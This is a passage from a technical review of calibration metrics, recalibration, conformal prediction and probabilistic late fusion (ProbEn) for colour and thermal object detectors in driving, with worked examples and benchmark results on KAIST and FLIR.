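| Faster R-CNN | 55.9 | 27.8 | 0.202 | 0.256 |
| DETR | 28.0 | 10.4 | 0.438 | 0.579 |

YOLO11m lost more than half of its mAP at night, yet its calibration error went down. The researchers conclude that YOLO detectors have more reliable scores than the others. But they set no minimum score when calculating the error, so a large number of detections with near-zero scores could explain most of the difference. The increases in calibration error for Faster R-CNN and DETR are somewhat better evidence that darkness worsens calibration, because each increase comes from comparing a detector with itself.

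Kuzucu, Oksuz and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of Object Detectors*, object to the usual alternative, which is to calculate D-ECE only for detections scored above 0.30. Papers that do this calculate AP from up to 100 detections per image, including very low-scoring ones, so they measure calibration and accuracy on different sets of detections. The fixed cut-off also favours some detectors. One of the five that Kuzucu and colleagues compared had the worst D-ECE at a cut-off of 0.30 and the best at 0.70. They recommend choosing a cut-off for each detector that balances missed objects, false alarms and inaccurate boxes, then measuring everything on the detections that remain. Those should be the final detections, because post-processing can alter calibration. *A Review of Uncertainty Calibration in Pretrained Object Detectors* (2022) reports that post-processing turned Faster R-CNN's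 object scores from underconfident to overconfident.

### Including the quality of the box

D-ECE treats a box that barely passes the IoU threshold the same as a perfect one. The localisation-aware calibration error (LaECE) of Oksuz and colleagues instead compares the score with a product:

target for the score = precision × mean IoU of the correct boxes

If a bin contains ten detections scored at 0.8 and eight are correct, with a mean IoU of 0.75, the D-ECE gap is zero. The LaECE target is precision times mean IoU, or 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6, so the LaECE gap is 0.2. The researchers calculate the error for each class and then average across classes, so that common classes such as cars do not dominate.

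Kuzucu and colleagues dropped the IoU threshold. In their version, LaECE₀, a box's confidence score should equal its expected IoU, which counts as zero if there is no object. A box that overlaps a car with an IoU of 0.48 has a target of 0.48, whereas a threshold of 0.5 would set its target to 0, as if no car were there.

A score calibrated to IoU is not the probability that an object is present. A score of 0.6 may mean that a car is certainly there but its box is rough, or that the box is accurate if there is a car, but there may not be one. Bayes' rule requires the probability of the class, so this score is the wrong input for multiplying the evidence of two sensors. Small position errors also lower IoU sharply for very small objects. A sideways shift of 2 pixels gives an IoU of 0.90 for a box 40 pixels wide but only 0.33 for a box 4 pixels wide. *Correctness Metric Matters* (2026) proposes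 a different measure of overlap for tiny people in infrared drone images, though it describes IoU as stable enough for vehicle-mounted cameras.

Probability-based detection quality (PDQ) brings missed objects back into the measurement. Hall, Dayoub and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistic Object Detection*, designed it for detectors that output a probability for every class and a box with uncertain corners. From the spread of the corners, one can calculate the probability that each pixel lies inside the box. PDQ then combines two qualities for each matched pair of a detection and a real object:

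pair quality = √(spatial quality × label quality)

Label quality is the probability that the detector assigned to the true class. Spatial quality is 1 if the detector assigns a probability of 1 to all the object's pixels and 0 to those outside the true box, and it falls towards 0 as the probabilities move away from these values. PDQ is the sum of the pair qualities divided by the total number of matched pairs, false alarms and missed objects. Suppose a detector matches one object with a spatial quality of 0.5 and a label quality of 0.9, misses another and raises one false alarm. The matched pair's quality is √(0.5 × 0.9), or about 0.67, and the PDQ is a third of that, or about 0.22.

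Hall and colleagues tested several detectors on 5,000 COCO photographs, ignoring detections scored below 0.5. All figures in the table are percentages.

| Detector | mAP | PDQ | Label quality | Spatial quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSD | 15.0 | 3.9 | 80.2 | 9.7 |
| SSD with Monte Carlo dropout | 15.8 | 12.8 | 74.0 | 39.9 |
| YOLOv3 | 29.7 | 5.7 | 95.8 | 6.2 |
| Faster R-CNN | 37.4 | 11.9 | 88.2 | 17.6 |
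| Faster R-CNN with box spread | 35.5 | 28.4 | 90.7 | 45.0 |

The last detector estimates the spread of a box from the overlapping boxes that non-maximum suppression would otherwise discard. This more than doubled the PDQ of Faster R-CNN, although mAP fell slightly. Ordinary detectors score badly partly because the test treats their boxes as almost perfectly certain, so adding nearly any margin of error improves the score. *A Mask-RCNN Baseline for Probabilistic Object Detection* (2019) reports that simple post-processing raised its detector's PDQ but did not solve the underlying problem.

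PDQ still depends on the score cut-off. When Hall and colleagues lowered the cut-off to 0.05, Faster R-CNN's false alarms rose from about 20,000 to 130,000. Its mAP rose to 39.0%, but its PDQ fell to 4.4%. Feng and colleagues point out in their 2020 review that PDQ also has no straightforward version for three-dimensional boxes. This limits its use with lidar.

Another weakness of PDQ is that it is not a proper scoring rule for the class, because the square root in its formula rewards overconfidence. For example, if there are two possible classes and one has a true probability of 0.7, a detector with fixed spatial quality maximizes its expected PDQ by assigning that class a probability of about 0.84.

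### Recalibrating a trained detector

Engineers can correct a detector's scores without retraining it. They run it on labelled data not used in training, compare its scores with the outcomes, and fit a function that turns the old scores into new ones.

Temperature scaling divides every logit by one number, the temperature T. Detector A's score of 0.9 has a logit of 2.2. Dividing by T = 2.6 gives 0.85, which is a score of 0.70. The same temperature turns 0.6 into 0.54 and 0.3 into 0.42, close to the true shares of 0.5 and 0.4. No temperature could turn 0.6 into exactly 0.5, because a logit above zero stays above zero. Platt scaling adds a second number that shifts all the logits up or down.

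Isotonic regression assumes only that boxes with higher scores are at least as likely to be correct, and it fits a non-decreasing step function to the data. For detector A, the share of correct boxes already rises with the score, so the new scores are simply those shares, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.7. If 80% of the middle group had been correct, more than the 70% in the top group, isotonic regression would have merged the two groups and given all 80 boxes their combined average of 0.74.

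None of these functions reverses the order of any two scores, so AP barely changes. When Kuzucu and colleagues applied the functions to Deformable DETR, a later version of DETR, on COCO, its D-ECE fell from 12.8% to 1.3% with isotonic regression and to 0.9% with Platt scaling. Cal-DETR, a version trained specifically for calibration, had a D-ECE of 8.7%. But the functions improve only the measure they are fitted to. The same Platt scaling raised LaECE from 13.2% to 16.3%.

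Similar corrections work for the error margins of boxes. *Can We Trust You?* (Feng, Rosenbaum and colleagues, 2019) used them to greatly reduce the calibration error of a lidar detector.

All these methods are limited by the data used to fit them. When Kuzucu and colleagues fitted isotonic regression on a different photograph collection, Objects365, the detector's D-ECE on COCO was 14.2%, worse than with no correction. A single function also cannot suit two conditions that need different corrections. If detections scored at 0.7 are right 80% of the time by day and 50% at night, a function fitted to an equal mixture of the two replaces 0.7 with 0.65, which is wrong for both. Refitting the function for each new condition requires labelled data from that condition, and *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026) describes recalibration without such labels as difficult.

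A correction fitted in one set of conditions sometimes works in another. On the Cityscapes driving dataset, isotonic regression cut Deformable DETR's LaECE₀ from 20.3% to 9.0%. The same correction, fitted in clear weather, cut it from 18.5% to 10.0% on similar scenes with artificial fog. But recalibration did not recover any of the objects lost in the fog. An overall error that counts missed objects, false alarms and inaccurate boxes stayed at about 69% in fog, compared with 57% in clear weather.

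*Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (Taylor, Picón and Dhakal, 2026) used calibrated probabilities to decide which detections to keep, but these were less accurate in real fog. If a missed object is as bad as λ false alarms, the best rule is to keep a detection when its probability is at least 1 ÷ (1 + λ), which is 9.1% for λ = 10. On held-out images from BDD100K, the dataset used for fitting, the probabilities had a calibration error of only 0.11 percentage points. In images of real fog from another dataset, DAWN, 17% of the detections with probabilities near 9.1% were real objects, so the rule discarded some detections just below the cut-off that it should have kept.

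### How conformal prediction works

Conformal prediction outputs a set of classes or an enlarged box rather than a corrected probability, with a guarantee about how often the set or box contains the truth. The guarantee holds for any detector, however poor its own uncertainty estimates.

The method needs a calibration set, which is again labelled data not used in training. For each detection in the set, one calculates an error. For boxes, this can be the largest distance by which the true box sticks out of the predicted one on any side. Suppose 19 calibration boxes have the following errors in pixels, sorted from smallest to largest:

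1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 3, 3, 3, 4, 4, 5, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, 11, 14, 23

Next comes the quantile step. If there are n calibration cases and α is the error rate one is willing to accept, the margin is the k-th smallest error, where

k = (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up

For 90% coverage, α is 0.1 and k is 20 × 0.9 = 18. The 18th error is 14 pixels, so the software adds 14 pixels to every side of each new box. A pedestrian's box of 40 by 100 pixels becomes 68 by 128, slightly more than doubling its area. For 95% coverage, the margin is the 19th error, 23 pixels, and the area roughly triples. Nineteen cases are too few to guarantee 99% coverage, because k would be 20.

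The enlarged box is guaranteed to contain a new true box with a probability of at least 1 − α if the calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable, meaning that every order in which they might have arrived is equally probable. The new box's error is then equally likely to have any rank from 1st to 20th among the 20 errors, so it has an 18-in-20 chance of being one of the 18 smallest. Random sampling from the same roads and weather meets this condition, but calibrating on clear days and then driving in fog violates it. *Adapting Prediction Sets to Distribution Shifts Without Labels* (2024) adds that updating the model has the same effect as a change in the data, so a vehicle's software would need recalibrating after each new version of the detector.

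Researchers can also give each side of the box its own margin. *Probabilistic Object Detection with Conformal Prediction* (2026) splits the permitted error equally among the four sides, so 90% coverage of the whole box requires 97.5% coverage of each side. That level needs at least 39 calibration cases.

A fixed margin can be too large for small objects. Adding 14 pixels to each side of a distant pedestrian's 10-by-25-pixel box multiplies its area by about eight. One can instead divide each calibration error by the detector's predicted standard deviation, find the quantile of these ratios, and multiply that quantile by the standard deviation of each new box. Boxes with larger predicted standard deviations then get wider margins. If the predicted standard deviations are poor, the margins will be inefficient, but the coverage guarantee still holds.

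### What the guarantee leaves out

The 90% coverage is an average over cases. If nine-tenths of the calibration boxes come from daytime and one-tenth from night, coverage could be 94.4% by day and 50% at night and still average 90%. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) shows that coverage can also fail for individual classes, and that overall coverage breaks down if the mix of classes changes, as it does when a car drives from a motorway into a city centre. Engineers can calibrate each class or condition separately, but rare ones may have too few examples.

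The probability of covering every box in a scene can also be much lower than the probability of covering each one. If a scene has ten objects, and each is covered with 90% probability independently of the others, all ten are covered only about 35% of the time.

Box guarantees usually apply only to objects that the detector found, which is their most serious omission for driving. If a detector finds 60% of pedestrians, and 90% of their enlarged boxes contain the true boxes, the method covers only 54% of all pedestrians.

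### Coverage and box sizes in practice

*Adaptive Bounding Box Uncertainties via Two-Step Conformal Prediction* (2024) addresses the risk that a detector gets an object's class wrong and so applies the wrong class's margin to the box. Its method first builds a set of plausible classes, then a range for the box. With a target of 90%, the ranges covered 88% of boxes on COCO, according to Taylor and colleagues, while those of an ordinary deep ensemble covered 21%. The method reached its target on Cityscapes and BDD100K. Fixed margins gave the tightest ranges when objects were similar in size, but margins that adapt to the object worked better when sizes varied. All of these figures exclude objects the detector missed.

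Taylor and colleagues report that Doula and colleagues (2024) replaced large sets of class labels with a single broader category. On a dataset of road scenes, the average set shrank from 6.16 classes to 1, with coverage of 90%. One broad category is easier for a person to read than a large set, but less specific than a single class. The study pooled all weather conditions, so its results cannot show whether coverage held in each.

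Other methods try to account for missed objects. In an early attempt on railway signals, Andéol and colleagues (2023) enlarged the detected boxes until they covered enough of the signals in each image. Enlarging boxes doesn't help when an image has no detections, and two of the three detectors could not meet the target at any box size.

In 2025, Andéol and colleagues calibrated the score cut-off first, then the boxes and classes. Taylor and colleagues repeated the test on COCO with the YOLOv8x detector and a total error budget of 10%. Most of the results matched, except those for the boxes. In one configuration, the original study enlarged boxes by a factor of 3.87 and the repeat by 1.30. The likely cause is a bug in the published code that misplaces boxes when images are processed in batches. In a smaller test of another configuration, switching to batches raised the factor from 1.24 to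 4.70, close to the original study's 4.54.

Even with the smaller boxes, the output was of limited use. The configuration that enlarged boxes by a factor of 1.30 averaged about 41 classes per set. Another averaged 0.75 classes per set but enlarged the boxes by a factor of 17.7. Both met the overall error budget. A method can always reach its coverage target by making its prediction sets large enough, so coverage figures mean little without the sizes of those sets.

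### Guarantees in fog and at night

Taylor and colleagues also tested what happens when the weather changes. They used conformal risk control, a variant that limits an average loss instead of the chance of missing the true box. Their loss was the share of real objects in an image that the detector missed, so undetected objects counted in full. The method chooses the highest score cut-off for which

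n ÷ (n + 1) × average loss on the calibration images + 1 ÷ (n + 1) ≤ α

With 99 calibration images and a limit of 20%, the average loss on those images can be at most 19.2%. This safety margin shrinks as the number of images grows.

On DAWN, a single cut-off for all weather missed 25.1% of objects in fog, and the missed share exceeded the 20% limit in 98% of 200 random splits of the data. Separate cut-offs for fog, rain, snow and sand kept the missed share between 18.8% and 19.4%, with 1.6 to 6.2 false alarms per image. On BDD100K, a cut-off calibrated on clear days missed 28% to 36% of objects at night. Recalibrating for each night condition brought the missed share back within the limit but produced 43 to 117 false alarms per image, too many to be of much use to a planner that brakes for objects in its path.

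Much stricter limits could not be met, because the detector missed 11% to 18% of the objects even at the lowest cut-off. It had been trained on everyday COCO photographs, so one trained on night driving would probably do better. The guarantee would still need calibration images from the conditions in which the car drives.

One proposed remedy is to give more weight to calibration cases that resemble the current conditions. *Conformal Prediction for Distribution-to-Distribution Regression* (2026) states that each weight must equal the ratio of the input's probability under current conditions to its probability in the calibration data. The relationship between inputs and true answers must also stay the same. Nobody knows these ratios exactly for camera images in fog, and a calibration set without fog has no suitable cases to weight.

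Using a separate cut-off for each condition avoids the need for such weights, but the vehicle then has to detect the current condition. The camera-based weather estimators that Taylor and colleagues tried could not reliably distinguish fog from other conditions, and fog is where the shared cut-off failed on DAWN.

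## Probabilistic ensembling and its results on colour and thermal images

A second sensor can add evidence that the first did not record, whereas recalibration can only correct a detector's score. Probabilistic ensembling (ProbEn), the late-fusion method that Chen and colleagues developed for colour and thermal cameras, combines the evidence from both and has no weights of its own to train.

### Deriving the rule

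Let y be the true class of a region of the scene, such as "pedestrian" or "background". Let x₁ be the colour data and x₂ the thermal data. The colour detector outputs p(y | x₁), the posterior probability of each class given the colour data, and the thermal detector outputs p(y | x₂). The goal is to compute p(y | x₁, x₂), the posterior given both.

The derivation starts from conditional independence given the class, which reads as a formula:

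p(x₁, x₂ | y) = p(x₁ | y) p(x₂ | y)

Bayes' rule for the two images together is:

p(y | x₁, x₂) ∝ p(x₁, x₂ | y) p(y)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". It leaves out a factor that is the same for every class, and we restore that factor at the end by making the probabilities add up to 1. Putting the first line into the second gives:

p(y | x₁, x₂) ∝ p(x₁ | y) p(x₂ | y) p(y)

Detectors do not output p(x₁ | y), the probability of an image given the class. But Bayes' rule for a single sensor makes p(x₁ | y) proportional to p(y | x₁) ÷ p(y), and the same holds for x₂. After both substitutions, the prior p(y) appears once above the line and twice below it, which leaves:

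p(y | x₁, x₂) ∝ p(y | x₁) p(y | x₂) ÷ p(y)

For each class, the ProbEn rule multiplies the two posteriors and divides by the prior. It then rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

The division is necessary because each posterior already contains the prior. Suppose one region in ten contains a pedestrian, and both images are so poor that they give the detectors no information. Both detectors then correctly output 0.1. Multiplying alone gives 0.01 for a pedestrian and 0.81 for background, which rescales to a pedestrian probability of 0.012, even though neither image provides evidence against a pedestrian. Dividing the products by the priors of 0.1 and 0.9 restores the probability to 0.1.

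With M sensors, the prior would enter M times instead of once, so the rule divides it out M − 1 times:

p(y | x₁, …, x_M) ∝ p(y | x₁) × … × p(y | x_M) ÷ p(y)^(M − 1)

The rule is simpler in logits. If sᵢ[k] is the logit that sensor i's detector computes for class k, the softmax function makes the posterior proportional to e raised to the power sᵢ[k]. Multiplying such powers adds their exponents, so:

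fused logit of class k = s₁[k] + … + s_M[k] − (M − 1) ln p(k)

A final softmax turns the fused logits into probabilities. If all classes have the same prior, the last term is the same for every class and has no effect, so ProbEn amounts to adding the logits. Chen and colleagues use equal priors by default. On the FLIR dataset, where cars outnumber bicycles ten to one, they also tried priors based on class frequency, but these gave worse results. Class counts provide no obvious prior for background, so they had to try a range of values for it.

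*Context-aware Bayesian Fusion for Multimodal Object Detection* (Venkatachalam, Islam and colleagues, 2026) uses the same rule in odds form, multiplying the prior odds by one likelihood ratio per sensor. ProbEn takes a detector's score as the posterior, whereas Venkatachalam and colleagues run each detector on a small set of samples with and without a pedestrian and record how often each score occurs in each case. If scores near 0.8 make up 12% of the scores for samples with a pedestrian and 2% for those without, a score of 0.8 has a likelihood ratio of 6, which at even prior odds gives a probability of 0.86. This builds a form of calibration into the fusion but requires labelled samples for every sensor.

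### What the rule does to scores

Suppose the colour detector scores a pedestrian at 0.80, the thermal detector scores the same pedestrian at 0.70, and the prior is even. The product for "pedestrian" is 0.80 × 0.70 = 0.56, and the product for "background" is 0.20 × 0.30 = 0.06. The combined score is 0.56 ÷ (0.56 + 0.06), or about 0.90.

The table compares this with two older ways of merging overlapping detections. Non-maximum suppression (NMS) keeps the higher score, and averaging takes the mean.

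| Colour score | Thermal score | NMS | Average | ProbEn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.86 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.85 | no detection | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 |

When both scores are above 0.5, ProbEn gives a higher score than either detector did, because two separate observations support the same conclusion. An average can never exceed the higher of the two scores, even when the detectors agree.

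With an even prior, a score of 0.5 is no evidence either way, and a lower score is evidence against the object. Scores of 0.95 and 0.05 are equally strong in opposite directions (odds of 19:1 and 1:19), so they cancel out. NMS would discard the thermal camera's score and report 0.95. Chen and colleagues show a KAIST scene in which the detectors misclassified statues as pedestrians. NMS kept the higher of the two scores for each false alarm, while ProbEn lowered the false alarms' scores and left the real pedestrian's score high.

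In the last row, the thermal detector produced no detection, so ProbEn leaves the colour detector's score unchanged. This treats a missing detection as no evidence either way, which is one of the method's more doubtful assumptions.

The rule also works with several classes. Suppose the colour detector gives probabilities of 0.5 for a cyclist, 0.4 for a pedestrian and 0.1 for background, while the thermal detector, which picks up the warm rider better than the bicycle, gives 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1. With equal priors, the products are 0.15, 0.24 and 0.01, which rescale to 0.375, 0.6 and 0.025. The probability that no one is there has fallen from 10% to 2.5%, but it is still uncertain whether the person is a cyclist or a pedestrian. A planner might therefore brake and allow for the movements of either.

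### Which detections to combine

Before it can multiply any scores, the software has to decide which detections belong to the same object. It puts the detections from all sensors into one pool and repeats these steps until the pool is empty:

1. Find the detection with the highest score in the pool.
2. Collect all detections whose boxes overlap it by more than a set intersection over union (IoU), for example 0.5. The highest-scoring detection belongs to this group too.
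3. From the group, pick the highest-scoring detection of each sensor.
4. Combine the scores and boxes of the picked detections into one output.
5. Remove the whole group from the pool.

NMS follows the same procedure but outputs the detection from step 1 unchanged.

Suppose the colour detector outputs a box at 0.80, a near-duplicate of it at 0.55, and a box around another person at 0.85. The thermal detector outputs one box at 0.70, in the same place as the 0.80 box. The software starts with the 0.85 box and outputs it with its score unchanged, because no other box overlaps it. It then takes the 0.80 box, whose group includes the duplicate and the thermal box. Step 3 leaves out the duplicate, because multiplying it in would count the colour image twice. The remaining scores of 0.80 and 0.70 combine to 0.90.

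Probabilistic ensembling ranks the person detected by both cameras above the person detected by only one. With NMS or averaging, the first person would rank lower, scoring 0.80 or 0.75 respectively against the second person's 0.85.

The overlap test relies on a pedestrian occupying the same place in both images. If poor alignment shifts one box sideways by half its width, the boxes do not match, and the software outputs two detections for one person, one of which counts as a false alarm. In a crowd, the colour box around one person can overlap the thermal box around a neighbour, and the software then treats them as two observations of one pedestrian and raises the score.

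### Why ensembles average and ProbEn multiplies

Deep ensembles average their members' scores instead of multiplying them, because all the members receive the same image. Each member represents one hypothesis about how to interpret that image. Since nobody knows which member's weights are right, averaging treats the hypotheses as equally likely.

Suppose five ensemble members run on the same colour image and each scores a region at 0.8. Averaging their scores gives 0.8. Multiplying their odds would give 4⁵, or 1,024 to 1, which is a probability of 99.9%, although the only evidence is still one colour image. A colour detector and a thermal detector each contribute an observation that the other lacks, so their likelihood ratios multiply.

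A vehicle could use both rules. If a colour ensemble has scores of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 and a thermal ensemble has 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, the software would first average within each sensor, to get 0.8 and 0.7, then multiply across sensors and normalise, to get 0.90.

Averaging across sensors can still be a fair approximation when the evidence is weak. Chen and colleagues cite a 1998 analysis by Kittler and colleagues, according to which averaging assumes that the posteriors stay close to the prior. With an even prior and scores of 0.52 and 0.53, ProbEn gives 0.55. Adding the two departures from the prior, 0.02 and 0.03, to 0.5 gives the same result, and such sums rank objects in the same order as averages do. For scores of 0.80 and 0.70, the sum is 1.0, or certainty, whereas ProbEn gives 0.90. Detectors routinely output scores far from the prior, so the approximation rarely applies.

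In *Strip-Fusion*, Kanu-Asiegbu and colleagues (2026) merged colour and thermal detections and found that averaging the two scores worked better than taking the maximum. However, their network exchanges colour and thermal features before it outputs any boxes, so both scores already depend on both images, much as in an ordinary ensemble. Their merging step also discards any box without a partner from the other branch, so an averaged score is never ranked against the score of a lone detection, which is where averaging does most harm. Even so, merging did not consistently improve on plain NMS. On KAIST, it lowered the log-average miss rate (LAMR) from 8.65% to 8.02% with three video frames, but raised it slightly, from 7.44% to 7.53%, with one.

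### Combining the boxes

The same reasoning applies to the position of the box. Suppose each detector gives a Gaussian distribution for a coordinate z, with mean μᵢ and variance σᵢ². If every position is equally likely beforehand, the prior has no effect, and the combined distribution is the product of the two:

p(z | x₁, x₂) ∝ exp(−(z − μ₁)² ÷ (2σ₁²) − (z − μ₂)² ÷ (2σ₂²))

Multiplying out the squares gives a term in z² with the factor −½(1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²) and a term in z with the factor μ₁/σ₁² + μ₂/σ₂². An exponent of this form belongs to another Gaussian, whose mean and variance are:

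μ = (μ₁/σ₁² + μ₂/σ₂²) ÷ (1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²)

σ² = 1 ÷ (1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²)

The fused position is an average in which each detector's weight is the inverse of its variance. The main text of the ProbEn paper gives the fused variance as 1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂², which is the inverse of the correct value, while the derivation in the appendix gives it correctly. The error should not affect the published scores, because the formula for the mean is correct in both places and the benchmarks score only the position of the box, but it would matter to anyone who passed the variance on to a planner.

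Suppose the colour detector places a pedestrian's centre at 100 pixels with a standard deviation of 2, and the thermal detector places it at 106 pixels with a standard deviation of 4. The inverse variances are 1/4 and 1/16, so the colour estimate gets four times the weight. The fused centre is (4 × 100 + 106) ÷ 5 = 101.2 pixels. The fused variance is 1 ÷ (1/4 + 1/16) = 3.2, which gives a standard deviation of 1.8 pixels, smaller than either detector's. Inverting the formula, so that the variance is 1/4 + 1/16, would wrongly give a standard deviation of 0.56 pixels.

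The fused variance does not depend on the means, so it is the same however far apart the boxes are. If the thermal detector had placed the centre at 112 pixels, the fused centre would move to 102.4, but the standard deviation would still be 1.8. Two estimates with these standard deviations should usually differ by only about 4.5 pixels. A gap of 12 suggests that one detector's standard deviation is too small, that the cameras are misaligned, or that the boxes belong to different people. The formula for deep ensembles, which adds the variance of the means, would give a standard deviation of 6.8 pixels here.

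The matching step partly limits this problem. Two boxes of equal size, one shifted sideways from the other, have an IoU above 0.5 only if the shift is less than a third of their width. That is about 13 pixels for a box 40 pixels wide, and 50 pixels for a pedestrian close to the car, whose box may be 150 pixels wide.

Chen and colleagues used one variance for all four numbers of a box and tried three ways of setting it: a constant, the inverse of the confidence score, and a variance output trained with the negative log-likelihood. For ProbEn with two cameras on KAIST, these gave LAMRs of 8.58%, 8.67% and 8.50%. Keeping the highest-scoring box unchanged gave 8.62%. The learned variances were best on FLIR too, but the differences are too small to show much about the quality of the variances. Moving a box by a few pixels barely changes the score on a benchmark that accepts any box with an IoU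 above 0.5.

### Results on KAIST

For the KAIST experiments, Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Faster R-CNN detectors, pretrained on COCO, on 7,601 image pairs with corrected labels. They tested them on 2,252 other pairs under the benchmark's "reasonable" setting, which ignores pedestrians under 55 pixels tall or marked as occluded. The table gives the LAMR in per cent, and lower is better.

| Method | Day | Night | All |
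|---|---|---|---|
| Colour detector alone | 14.56 | 27.42 | 18.67 |
| Thermal detector alone | 24.59 | 7.76 | 18.99 |
| Both lists pooled, nothing merged | 37.92 | 22.61 | 32.68 |
| Average of scores | 21.68 | 15.16 | 19.53 |
| Average of logits | 18.78 | 11.70 | 16.28 |
| NMS | 13.25 | 6.42 | 10.78 |
| Learned weights on the logits | 10.70 | 6.11 | 9.08 |
| ProbEn, scores only | 10.21 | 5.45 | 8.62 |
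| ProbEn, scores and boxes | 9.93 | 5.41 | 8.50 |

Most of the improvement comes from using two cameras with any sensible merging rule. NMS alone cut the LAMR from 18.67% to 10.78%, and ProbEn cut it by another 2.3 points. Chen and colleagues were surprised by how well NMS worked, and point out that it beat 8 of the 12 published methods they compared. For each object separately, NMS lets the colour detector dominate where the light is good and the thermal detector where it is not.

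Averaging the scores performed worse than using either camera alone. By day, it gave an LAMR of 21.68%, compared with 14.56% for the colour detector alone, because low-confidence thermal detections lowered the scores of pedestrians that the colour detector had found with high confidence.

The average of two logits is half their sum, so averaging and adding rank objects that both cameras detected in the same order. The two rules can differ only in how they rank these objects against those that a single camera detected, and that difference alone accounts for the gap between 16.28% and 8.62%. ProbEn's advantage over averaging on this benchmark therefore depends heavily on how it treats objects that one camera missed.

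Chen and colleagues also trained a logistic regression to weight each sensor's logit, using overlapping detections labelled correct or false. ProbEn is the special case in which both weights are 1. In principle, learned weights could correct for evidence that the sensors share. The paper's text describes the learned version as marginally better than ProbEn, but its tables show ProbEn ahead, at 8.62% against 9.08% (lower is better). Either way, training the weights gained little on this dataset.

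### Adding detectors that share their evidence

The lowest error rates came from adding a third detector that uses both cameras. Chen and colleagues tried their own feature-level fusion network and two networks by other groups, MLPD and GAFF, both from 2021. On their own, these three had LAMRs of 14.48%, 7.58% and 6.48%. (A second table in the paper lists GAFF at 6.38%.)

| Detectors combined | NMS | ProbEn |
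|---|---|---|
| Colour, thermal | 10.78 | 8.50 |
| Colour, thermal, own feature-level network | 12.11 | 7.66 |
| Colour, thermal, MLPD | 7.13 | 6.76 |
| Colour, thermal, GAFF | 6.36 | 5.14 |
| MLPD, GAFF | 7.24 | 5.38 |

ProbEn was better than NMS in every row, and with GAFF it reached an LAMR of 5.14%, well below any earlier published result in the comparison. Using NMS to combine GAFF with the two single-camera detectors brought almost no improvement, so the gain here depended on the fusion rule. ProbEn's gain over GAFF alone came entirely from daytime images, where the LAMR fell from 8.35% to 6.04%. At night it rose slightly, from 3.46% to 3.59%.

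These combinations break the assumption behind the derivation, because GAFF receives the same colour and thermal images as the other two detectors. Bayes' rule therefore does not justify multiplying their scores, and the improvement is an empirical finding. The improvement also required adjusting GAFF's logits with a temperature and a shift to make its scores comparable with the others.

The evidence for these smaller differences is weak. Chen and colleagues concede that the gains from combining overlapping detectors "may not be statistically significant" and that overfitting may be a problem, since the available datasets are small. The paper also gives two different results for the colour, thermal and feature-level detectors combined without box fusion, 11.00% in one table and 8.54% in another. Fusing the boxes therefore improved that combination by either 3.3 or 0.9 points.

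### Results on FLIR

FLIR is a weaker test of the theory because all three detectors combined on it use the thermal image. Its colour images have no labels, so Chen and colleagues could not train a colour-only detector. They instead combined a thermal detector with an early-fusion network and a feature-level fusion network. The test set had 1,258 images, 768 of them from daytime. The table gives the average precision (AP) in per cent over people, cars and bicycles, where higher is better.

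| Method | AP |
|---|---|
| ThermalDet, the best earlier result | 74.60 |
| Thermal detector alone | 79.24 |
| Early fusion | 78.80 |
| Feature-level fusion | 80.53 |
| Three detectors, average of scores (best variant) | 83.03 |
| Three detectors, NMS (best variant) | 83.31 |
| Three detectors, ProbEn | 83.76 |

ProbEn improved on the best earlier result by 9.2 points, but the feature-level network had already gained 5.9 of those before any late fusion. Chen and colleagues attribute the strength of their thermal detector to better pretraining. Combining three detectors added another 3.2 points, nearly all of which NMS could also achieve. ProbEn scored 0.45 points higher than the best version of NMS. When they combined only the thermal and feature-level detectors and didn't fuse the boxes, NMS scored slightly higher than ProbEn, at 82.34 against 82.26.

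Averaging did far less harm than on KAIST, probably because detectors that share a thermal image tend to find the same objects, so fewer lone detections compete with the averaged scores.

The paper's abstract reports a relative improvement of more than 13% on both datasets. For FLIR, this matches the AP of 84.4 given in the text, but the 83.76 in the tables gives an improvement of 12.3%. The thermal detector's AP of 79.24 in the table is also doubtful, because its APs for the three classes (62.63, 84.04 and 87.11) average 77.9. The averages for the other detectors are correct. If 77.9 is right, early fusion did beat the thermal camera alone, as stated in the text.

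Label errors limit what anyone can conclude from half-point differences. Chen and colleagues show consecutive FLIR frames where the annotators marked a person in one but not the next, and other frames where they left out bicycles and people altogether. If a detector finds an unlabelled cyclist, the evaluation counts it as a false alarm.

### Where the benchmarks stand in 2026

KAIST is still widely used. *Descriptor* (2026), which introduces a newer colour and thermal dataset and also covers FLIR's history, notes that KAIST's resolution is low by today's standards and that researchers had to correct the labels of both its test and training images. New methods have not clearly achieved lower error rates than ProbEn. In the comparison by Kanu-Asiegbu and colleagues, a network called MS-DETR had the lowest LAMR, at 6.13%, and their own method reached 7.44%. They did not include ProbEn with GAFF,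 which would have come first with 5.14%.

However, results from different papers are only loosely comparable. *Learning to recover weak signals* reports a LAMR of 9.2%, the best in its table, and lists an older network, MBNet, at 10.5%, but Chen et al. and Kanu-Asiegbu et al. both list MBNet at 8.13%. *MSAFusion* reports 11.18% for a network designed to be small, and states that several published detectors do better.

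The "reasonable" setting also makes the task look closer to solved than it is. When Kanu-Asiegbu and colleagues counted every pedestrian, including small and hidden ones, MS-DETR's LAMR rose from 6.13% to 20.64%.

Most recent work on FLIR uses FLIR-Aligned, a version of the dataset that researchers made by removing misaligned image pairs after criticism of the poor alignment. It has 5,142 pairs, about half the original number, and scores on it are not comparable with ProbEn's 83.76. *InfraNet* (Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports an AP of up to 89.5% with both cameras. A version that used colour images during training but ran on thermal images alone reached 88.5%. On this benchmark, a colour camera on the vehicle adds about one point to a good thermal detector's AP.

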